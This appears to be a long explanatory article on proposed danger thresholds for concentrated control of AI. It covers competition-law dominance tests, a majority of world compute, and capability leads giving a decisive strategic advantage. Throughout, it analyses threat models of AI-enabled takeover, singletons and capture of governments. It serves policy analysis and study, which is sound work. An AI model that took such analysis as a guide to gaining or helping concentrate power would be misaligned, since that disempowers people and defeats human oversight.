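# Proposed thresholds for when control of AI becomes dangerous

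## How dangerous control differs from market concentration

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed several danger thresholds for artificial intelligence. A danger threshold is a level of some quantity, or a condition, beyond which one actor's control of AI would threaten other people's ability to resist that actor. The actor may be a person, a company, a government or a coalition acting as one. The main candidates are a majority of the world's AI computing power, a lead in capability large enough to overpower rivals, sole possession of AI that can do AI research, a majority of world economic output, and independence from human cooperation. All of them are meant to mark the point at which a large AI company, or a government that holds most of the AI, becomes a different kind of danger from a monopolist.

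Most of the proposed thresholds depend on compute, the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, need a great deal of it. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that they also need cloud infrastructure, data, skilled labour, electricity and water, and these needs favour companies that already control several layers of the digital economy. Automated AI research means that AI systems do all AI research and development. Such systems could build better successors, so the first organisation to have them might pull far ahead of everyone else.

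### What competition law measures

Governments already use competition law to protect buyers from companies that grow too strong. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) describes the harms as higher prices, worse products, less innovation and narrower choice. Article 102, the European Union's rule on dominant firms, allows a company to win a dominant position on its merits and prohibits only the abuse of that position. A firm is dominant when it can act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers.

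To decide whether a firm is dominant, officials first define its market by identifying which rival products constrain it and in which geographic area. Then they look at the firm's share of that market. Under the EU Court of Justice's 1991 AKZO judgment, a sustained share of 50% or more is by itself evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. The court has also found dominance at shares between 40% and 45%. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%, but possible where customers depend on the firm or its rivals cannot expand. Officials also consider how hard it is for new firms to enter the market. In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, such as AI, they give high shares less weight because those shares may not last.

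American courts expect a high market share before they find monopoly power. Hovenkamp (2025), in *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power*, traces their approach to a 1945 case about aluminium, in which Judge Learned Hand thought 33% of a market clearly too little for a monopoly, 64% doubtful and 90% enough. Federal appeals courts have since mostly looked for a share between 65% and 80%. In the 2025 case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg observed that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power below 75%, and put Meta's share at under 54%.

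American thresholds are lower for mergers because the aim is to stop concentration before it happens. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use an index that sums the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Six equal firms score about 1,667, and a merger between two of them raises the score by about 556, to 2,222. Under the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The FTC under Andrew Ferguson kept these Biden-era guidelines, citing the value of stability.

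Hovenkamp treats market share as a clue to whether a firm can raise the market price by selling less. The attempt fails if rivals sell more to fill the gap or buyers switch to something else. Even a firm with 90% of the market has no such power if rivals can expand instantly and at no cost, but a fairly low share may be enough if they cannot expand at all. Hovenkamp thinks digital rivals can usually expand cheaply. That description fits AI poorly, since every extra chatbot user takes up chip time and large firms can reserve scarce capacity years in advance, as Marciniak points out.

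### One market, and a state able to enforce

All these figures describe one market at a time. A company's share of chatbot subscriptions does not indicate its position in cloud services, chips or military systems. Market share also excludes the models that a company keeps for itself, because they are not sold. AI companies already use some models that they have not released to the public.

Competition enforcement is also slow. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes near-monopoly shares in several layers of the AI supply chain and reports that no authority had yet completed an enforcement action in them. It also describes the length of cases as a problem in markets that change this quickly.

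A deeper assumption is that somebody can make the company obey. Google's advertising business shows how this normally works. In September 2026 a US judge ordered Google to change the system behind its advertising monopoly but refused the break-up that the government had sought (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The Justice Department and 17 states had wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the server that publishers use to manage their ad space (Montoya, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, 2026). The European Commission looked at the same conduct and concluded that only a sale would fix it (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026). The authorities disagree about what to order, but there has been little question of whether Google would comply.

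That background condition can weaken without any change in a company's market share. The enforcer can change. Fortes (2026), in *Slaughter ruling, Ferguson move narrow FTC, DOJ merger differences*, expects people to remember the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter for transforming the FTC's independence. The state can also be the monopolist. Article 102 covers the autonomous conduct of undertakings, the EU's word for businesses, and the European Commission notes that it does not apply where legislation has removed any possibility of competition. A government could therefore create the most concentrated AI industry in the world by combining all its country's AI developers by statute, and Article 102 would not apply.

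### Power as the defeat of resistance

A definition from sociology comes closer to the worry about control of AI than the EU's test of dominance does. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The EU's test covers only whether a firm can ignore competitors, customers and consumers, whereas Weber's definition covers anyone who might resist, including courts, tax inspectors, voters, employees and armies.

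Weber also distinguished monopoly from a stronger form of power that his translators call imperative control, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has economic power, because it dictates the terms on which they trade. It has imperative control only if its managers can give those banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders are. An AI developer that doubles its prices is exercising economic power. It would have imperative control over a ministry if it could tell the ministry to drop an investigation and the ministry did so as a matter of course. Weber thought that economic power shades into imperative control, with many steps between "mere indebtedness and debt slavery", and he saw this as a reason to define the concepts sharply.

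Marciniak describes one of the steps in between, called private governance. A provider's terms of service may determine what research people can do with a model, how long the provider keeps their data and when it suspends an account. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people have no effective way to have them reviewed. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and would add transparency, interoperability between systems, a say for workers and enforceable remedies. The state must still be strong enough to impose those remedies.

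### Definitions of the extreme case

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from Weber's idea of the state and describe what happens when no such state is left. Under their three-part definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

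- **Acquiring power.** An actor may have better AI than others, through a lead that grows slowly, a sudden burst of self-improvement, or the hacking or seizure of systems. It may have more chips. Or it may simply gain more from AI that many people can use, as a government with a large security apparatus might, or a developer that sells to everyone and captures almost all of the profit.
- **Disempowering a majority.** This may be political, as in a coup; economic, as when AI displaces most paid labour; military, up to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, superiority sufficient for world domination; or a matter of controlling what people know and believe.
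- **Entrenchment.** Rulers may no longer need the officials and soldiers who could once desert them. Rivals may be unable to catch up, and AI systems may carry a leader's values on after the leader's death.

Market dominance is at most an example of the first part. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share is above the EU threshold and above what nearly every American court has required. Yet governments can still stop Nvidia. The OECD reports that the company gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after authorities in several jurisdictions raised concerns.

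The definition has a weakness as a warning sign, because it excludes an actor that could disempower most people but has not yet done so. Entrenchment may become clear only once it is too late to act, so a useful threshold has to come earlier, at a point outsiders can observe while they can still respond.

*Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a simpler and more demanding test, which is whether a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. This widens the scope from one market or country to all important decisions. The test also counts people rather than organisations, so a company whose thousands of employees can refuse to cooperate is less concentrated than one where AI has replaced them. Hadshar argues that even seizing the most powerful government would fall short, though it could be a large step,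 because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. By Hadshar's figures, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of it.

Hadshar illustrates the danger with an invented story about a US government council that directs the country's AI development and relies on AI systems from a company called Apex. Apex wants to merge with a rival, which would give the new firm 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI. The president proposes to block the deal, but the council's economic models predict collapse and China pulling ahead, and the proposal fails. A merger of that size is well within the range that US agencies presume harmful, and nothing in the story suggests that the law has been repealed. However, the officials can no longer judge the merger without advice from Apex's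 own AI. Hadshar does not propose 60% as a threshold for danger, and the argument does not depend on that figure.

Hadshar takes seriously the argument that concentration could reduce other AI risks. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse them. Hadshar thinks the overall effect on these risks is unclear, and notes that the struggle to achieve concentration could push actors into reckless bets.

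### A monopolist in court and a small firm beyond it

A company with 80% of a chatbot market would be over the EU's threshold and at or above the level that most American courts look for. It might overcharge or let its product stagnate, but a court could order it to split up, and it would have to obey. The court might decline to give that order, as the American judge did with Google, but it would still have the authority to do so.

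Now suppose that another company has 20% of the same market, below both the EU's 40% and Judge Hand's 33%. It keeps its best models for its own use. The tax office, the police and the courts all depend on software that only this company can maintain, and officials who move against it find that their systems stop working. A judge can rule against it, but the ruling will have no effect. The chatbot monopolist has four times its market share, but the 20% firm is more powerful by Weber's definition because it can get its way against the state, which the monopolist has to obey.

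The 20% firm in the example is plainly dominant in software for public administration, and a competition lawyer might argue that this is the relevant market. A good competition authority would rightly agree, but it would have no means of enforcing its finding.

Market share is still relevant in this example. Marciniak describes a loop in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. An 80% share might be how a company becomes impossible to restrain, but some other measure would be needed to tell when that had happened.

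### The four parts of a threshold

Any threshold, in law or in a forecast, needs a quantity to measure, an actor to measure it for, a level, and a consequence that is supposed to follow. The EU's presumption of dominance and the most familiar danger threshold, a majority of the world's compute, both have all four.

| | EU presumption of dominance | Majority of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of sales in one defined market, or of users where the product is free | Share of operating AI compute, either owned or used |
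| Actor | One business | A company, a government or a coalition |
| Level | 50% or more, over a sustained period | More than 50% |
| Consequence | Evidence of dominance, which brings a special duty not to distort competition | Others can no longer resist the holder |

Changing any one part of a threshold can change whether it is crossed. If three companies in the same country each have a fifth of the world's compute, none of them has a majority, but their government has one if it can command all three. Counting chips isn't enough to determine whether it can, because that depends on law and politics. The European Commission treats dominance as something a firm either has or lacks, although market power comes in degrees. Power over resistance also comes in degrees, so a sharp danger line needs a reason for being set where it is.

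Thresholds for dominance and for danger differ most in what follows from crossing them. When a court finds a firm dominant, the law imposes a special duty on it. The claim that whoever holds 51% of the world's chips can overrule a government is a prediction, which no law can make true, and it needs an argument for why that share would give the holder that power. Mistakes in a danger threshold are also more serious. Judges can adjust a 50% threshold for dominance in the next case if it turns out to be a poor guide, but if a danger threshold is too high, an actor may become dangerous before reaching it, and by then nobody may be able to correct the figure.

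## A majority of the world's AI compute

An actor crosses this threshold when it controls more than half of the world's operating AI compute. A narrower version counts only frontier compute, meaning the chips leading developers use to build and run their most capable models. In both versions, an actor with a majority can supposedly outdo everyone else combined, so nobody can resist it.

This threshold has no standard formulation. It appears mostly in informal arguments and in scenarios such as Hadshar's Apex merger story. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to giving the reasoning behind it. The essay uses "hegemon" to mean an entity that superintelligence has made too strong, economically or politically, for its rivals to contain, even together. It recommends tracking national shares of AI compute as one sign of this, but doesn't say what percentage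 would be worrying.

In an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast how much compute the two competing companies will be able to buy. He did not propose 50% as a danger line. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, calls control over compute a tool of domination but gives no figure.

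The worry that a private actor could hold a majority of the world's AI compute is fairly new. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described control over computation as "fairly widely distributed", and its warnings about centralisation mostly concerned governments that might take control of chips. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on a scenario game called Intelligence Rising, described compute as a dominant factor skewing power at the frontier.

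### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. Compute buys AI labour and AI research.
2. An actor with over half of the world's compute has more than all its rivals combined.
3. Those rivals therefore cannot catch up, even by pooling what they have.
4. An actor that nobody can catch can overrule everybody else.

A majority of the world's AI compute is by definition more than all the other shares combined, but the rest of the argument rests on empirical claims that could be false.

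### What compute buys

There is good evidence that more compute improves AI. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to a correlation between training compute and capability that has held for over a decade. Developers spend as if they expect it to continue. OpenAI, for example, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on payroll. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users.

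AI labour would come from inference. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, guesses that a gigawatt of chips could sustain the equivalent of roughly a million white-collar workers once models can fully do such jobs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Half of that would give its holder the equivalent of 15 million workers, ten times the 1.5 million people who run Amazon by Hadshar's count. It is not obvious that a workforce of that size could overrule the world. The same forecast projects around 370 gigawatts by 2031, and half of that would be 185 million workers even if chips became no more efficient. The value of a majority therefore depends heavily on the year, and may be small before AI can do people's jobs.

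The developer with the most compute does not always have the best models either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. Yet Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips and OpenAI about 1.7 million. That difference is small, though, so it is weak evidence about the effect of having five or ten times as much compute as a rival.

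A developer's rising share of compute may also result from a lead in capability that it already has. Dylan Patel says that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A developer with better models can therefore outbid others for chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX had been using for its own AI developer.

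### Why the line would be at half

Suppose a leader holds 35% of the world's compute and five rivals hold 13% each. The leader has 2.7 times as much as any rival but not a majority. If two rivals pool their compute, they have 26% and are still behind. Three together have 39%, more than the leader, and all five have 65%.

If a leader holds 51% of the world's AI compute and its only rival holds 49%, the leader has crossed the threshold but has only 1.04 times its rival's compute, an advantage that would barely matter. A leader with 35% could dominate every individual competitor if each held a much smaller share. A majority therefore matters in its own right only if all the other holders act as a coalition.

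If the leader has a share *s* of the world's AI compute and rivals can jointly use a fraction *c* of the rest, the leader outweighs them when *s* > *c*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% if rivals can pool everything without loss (*c* = 1), 33% if they can combine only half of their compute, and 20% if they can combine only a quarter. It can also exceed 50%. If rivals' software gets twice as much out of each chip, *c* could be 2, and the threshold would then be 67%.

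How much compute rivals would pool depends on politics. The LessWrong essay argues that rivals will join forces if they have time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. An actor becomes a hegemon, on this view, by gaining power faster than threatened actors can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. A reader's comment on the essay adds that copies of one company's AI can probably coordinate better with each other than with other companies' AIs, which would favour a single leader over a coalition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open whether the speedup from combining compute would outweigh the slowdowns from centralisation.

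Competition law could also make it harder for rivals to combine. If the shares in the example were market shares, a merger between two of the 13% rivals would raise the concentration index used by American officials by 338 points to 2,408. The officials would presume the merger harmful, even though it would make the leader easier to resist.

This suggests that 50% of the world's AI compute is too high a threshold for danger if rivals are slow to combine or unable to. The figure is right only if one actor faces a perfectly united rest of the world.

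### How long a majority would last

Rivals can also try to catch up by acquiring new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that growth rate, a leader can lose its majority within a year. For example, a leader with 51 of 100 units that gets a quarter of the next 200 ends the year with 101 of 300, or 34%. To keep its majority, it has to get about half of the new compute each year.

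Slower growth would protect the leader's share. If the stock grew by only 25% in a year, the same leader, again getting a quarter of the new chips, would fall only from 51% to 46%. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in AI capacity will slow to about that rate by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A majority won in the early 2030s could therefore be much harder to undo than one won today.

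Spending more money does not quickly fix such shortages. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it depends on Carl Zeiss for mirrors. Dylan Patel expects output to reach about 100 machines a year by 2030 and does not expect it to accelerate much in the next few years, however profitable that would be.

A company can gain the use of existing chips much faster than new ones can be built. Anthropic got access to Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, through a single contract. A company that rents compute also depends on the owner. Dylan Patel questions whether Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell OpenAI and Anthropic 70% to 80% of the world's new compute, and thinks the price would have to rise several-fold.

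### What Epoch AI counts

Most of the figures on compute shares come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI cautions that this ratio does not perfectly reflect real performance, which depends on the task.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total chip sales, mostly from chip makers' reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers to estimate who owns the chips. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and their capital spending. It repeats the calculation with many plausible combinations of inputs and reports the median, usually with a 90% interval.

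Estimating how much compute each developer uses takes further steps, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by working out which Nvidia chips OpenAI had probably added each year and how much power each needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million, so the estimate looks fairly solid.

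The estimate for Google DeepMind is much rougher. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly chips of its own design. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used about 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. DeepMind's share could be from 32% to 67%, because Google discloses only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also runs some DeepMind models.

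The world total is also uncertain. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers. The chips may then wait weeks or months for assembly, shipping and installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the typical delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

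### One stock of chips, many shares

The choice of total makes a large difference. Dividing Epoch AI's median estimates of use by each possible total gives these shares for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 9% | 11% | 15% | 28% |
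| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 8% | 10% | 13% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 6% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 5% | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| All five | 6.13 | 31% | 38% | 51% | 100% |

The five developers' combined share could be well below half or just above it, depending on how long it takes to switch chips on. The 51% figure is probably too high, because a two-quarter delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from their parent companies' running chips. Epoch AI thinks the five used less than half.

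No single developer is close to a majority on any of these measures. Even the top of DeepMind's 90% interval, 2.55 million, is only 21% of the smallest world total. The last column is a rough measure of frontier compute, and it overstates OpenAI's share, at 28%, because it leaves out Chinese developers and the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to grow.

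Ownership looks far more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers because of their huge data centres, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates because the 71% falls to about 61% without Meta, even with Oracle included.

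Together, the hyperscalers own a clear majority of the world's AI compute, but they currently compete and would amount to one actor only if they coordinated. They also rent out much of what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so the same chip can count towards Microsoft's share of ownership and OpenAI's share of use. Both companies have some control over that chip, because OpenAI decides what it does now and Microsoft decides whether to renew the lease.

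Some chips are hard to assign to a developer even by who uses them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this hardware out of OpenAI's total and notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. For a danger threshold, it seems right to count chips toward whoever can redirect them to a new purpose in a crisis.

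### The American majority

If the threshold applies to countries, the United States has already crossed it. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives the same figures and puts the European Union at 5%.

Some of what the argument predicts has happened. The *Blueprint* concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI on their own, even as they come to depend on it economically and for their security. But China has not lost the ability to resist. Its developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, and IAPS notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4, released the year before, for roughly a tenth of the training cost.

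One explanation is that nobody controls the whole American 75%. Private companies held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, by Epoch AI's count. American firms compete with each other and rent chips to foreign customers, including some Chinese ones. Another explanation is that AI labour is not yet good enough for holding a majority of it to be decisive. A sceptic would say the argument is wrong. The American case cannot settle this, because no government has taken control of such a majority and tried to use it against everyone else.

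National shares of AI compute are also hard to measure. The *AI Chip Owners* estimates assign compute to the country where a company has its headquarters, but American companies often build data centres abroad, where another government could seize them or cut off their power. Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, while its median estimate of officially sold Nvidia compute there is 400,000.

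American policy analysts tend to favor pursuing a national lead in compute. The Center for a New American Security (2025) expects a robust compute supply to decide whether the United States leads in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and recommends that a coalition pool its land, power, capital and supply chains. If that coalition acted as one, it too would probably hold a majority of the world's AI compute. Anyone who considers a majority dangerous in itself has to explain why the coalition's would be safe. That explanation would have to be about the coalition's institutions, since its share would be at least as large as that of the United States alone.

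### From chips to power

The main objection is that controlling chips does not directly give anyone power over people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. Hadshar points out that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions.

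The majority argument has a serious gap. Its steps about compute show at most that competitors cannot build an equal AI workforce, but courts, voters and armies do not need one to resist. Data centres are large, immobile and use a lot of electricity. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have powered about 1.5 million American homes. A government with loyal police can disconnect them. A company with 51% of the world's compute would still have to obey that government unless it had also made officials dependent on its systems, won over the security forces or found some other way to stop the government from acting.

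The best reply is that compute is a good warning sign of power, though not power itself. Influence over officials is hard to measure, and a developer can keep its best model secret. But chips are physical objects that take years of investment to produce, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and IAPS reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Outsiders can therefore track a build-up through sales, construction and electricity supply, and governments can interrupt it, as the United States has done to China with export controls. On this view, an actor's control of a majority of compute would be a reason to look closely at its other sources of power. This supports tracking compute, but it gives no reason to set the threshold at 50% in particular.

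Counting compute is slow in practice. Epoch AI did not publish its estimates of use for December 2025 until September 2026, and OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Goodman would require companies to reveal how much compute they control, whom they allocate it to, including themselves, and on what pricing terms. Regulators would need much the same information to enforce a share cap. If the world's stock of compute tripled again, as it did in 2025, an actor that began the year with a third of it and took 60% of the new chips would end the year with a majority. If estimates took as long as the latest ones did, outsiders would learn of this more than eight months later.

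## A capability lead large enough for decisive advantage

An actor with less than half of the world's compute could still overpower everyone else if its AI were much better than theirs. Some analysts therefore base the threshold on capability lead, which is how far one actor's best AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. They consider the lead dangerous once it gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination.

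The definition describes an ability that its holder may never use. A leader that used it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democracy.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises his argument as saying that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects. With a six-month lead, for example, a project would finish a two-week takeoff before its rival had started, but would be only slightly ahead throughout a twenty-year one.

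Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build, to see how long leads usually are. The second country was 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb and 60 on missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets. For satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap was between one and four months. Most of these gaps are longer than a takeoff that lasts days or weeks, and all are much shorter than a takeoff that lasts decades.

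Even a rival that starts its own takeoff before the leader finishes can lose badly. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with a leader six months ahead. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from human effort. After that, most of it comes from the AI itself, which needs only three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, when its rival is still three months from the point where progress speeds up.

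Followers can narrow a leading project's advantage by copying its methods, but a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand those methods well enough to imitate them. Bostrom compares followers to racing cyclists, who get shelter from the wind behind the rider in front only while they stay close.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an opposing view in KatjaGrace's guide. Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Today's developers are much larger. At the prices Dylan Patel gives, the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $19 billion to $29 billion a year. A budget of that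 size lowers the required jump to between 350-fold and 530-fold, which is still enormous.

A reader of the guide objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, since outmatching its armies might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries.

KatjaGrace adds that very capable AI does not necessarily give its developer any strategic advantage. A company might build AI that could outperform the rest of humanity and then sell it to thousands of organisations, each using its copies for its own purposes. The company would be rich, but the copies would not act together on its behalf.

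### A threshold defined by its result

A lead large enough for world domination is clearly dangerous, but the definition doesn't say how large that is. Officials can count an actor's chips in advance, but they would learn whether its lead was large enough only if it tried to dominate. To be useful as a warning, this threshold needs a measurable proxy, such as months of lead or test scores, and an argument for why that proxy indicates the ability to dominate.

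In 2019, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years would probably have been enough for one great power to defeat all the others. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and the Germany of 1939 would have wreaked havoc in the world of 1910. He assumed a fairly gradual transition, in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster.

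Kokotajlo then supposed that the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup in progress. A required lead of thirty years becomes three years at ten times the pace and less than four months at 100 times. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo concluded that even a gradual transition had at least a 30% chance of producing a single AI project that could take over the world.

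The 30-year figure is a guess based on imaginary wars, because no country has ever had such a lead over all the others at once. Real conquests are hard to interpret too. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but readers of KatjaGrace's guide pointed out that disease and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies as well. If so, the size of the lead would be a worse guide to who would win, since much would depend on who joined whom.

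### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The argument had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current level.

If the leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 ideas a year, the lead is two years. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 500 ideas a year and can close the same gap in about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

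Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. In reality, a leader might make only 10% of its new discoveries itself and take the other 90% from public research. Most of its acceleration then comes from research that also speeds up its rival, like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

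Kokotajlo still thinks that a short lead would be enough and that short leads are common, but he no longer assumes that the leader would probably keep one for several years. He thinks a company might do so if it was doing about 30% of the strategically important research when the transition began, though he offers no calculation for that figure. He also points out that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could take it over through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism. That could require a much smaller advantage than winning a war.

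### The same three months at two speeds

The effect of speed is easiest to see in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the doubling time of this length at 5.5 months for the best closed models, which developers do not let others download. At that rate, a leader three months ahead has AI that can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's can, such as 12 hours compared with about eight.

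At ten times the pace, the length of these tasks would double about every 17 days, and the same three-month lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks about 44 times as long as the rival's. The rival's AI would then manage only tasks of about 16 minutes, so it could do hardly any of the leader's work.

According to Epoch AI, four months of progress in 2026 equals about 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Three months of progress would equal about 6 points at the current pace and about 60 points at ten times that pace, which is more than seven times the gap between those two models.

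These figures assume the lead is still three months after progress speeds up. If the acceleration comes from research shared by everyone, as in Kokotajlo's example of the wind, the gap in capability stays at a factor of 1.5 and the lead shrinks to about nine days. If each project's own AI drives its progress and they keep their discoveries secret, the lead can stay at three months while the gap grows to a factor of 44. A leader that begins to automate its research therefore has much more to gain from secrecy.

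The table makes the same conversion for Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, showing how many years of progress at the historical pace each lead would represent.

| Lead | At the ordinary pace | At 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 years | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

A three-month lead would equal 2.5 years of progress at the earlier pace if progress sped up tenfold, far short of the 30-year standard, and 25 years if it sped up 100-fold, still slightly short. These figures probably overstate the lead, because the standard concerns armies and economies. An AI system's test scores could improve ten times faster while shipyards and missile factories worked at about the same speed as before.

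### Months, monopoly and sabotage

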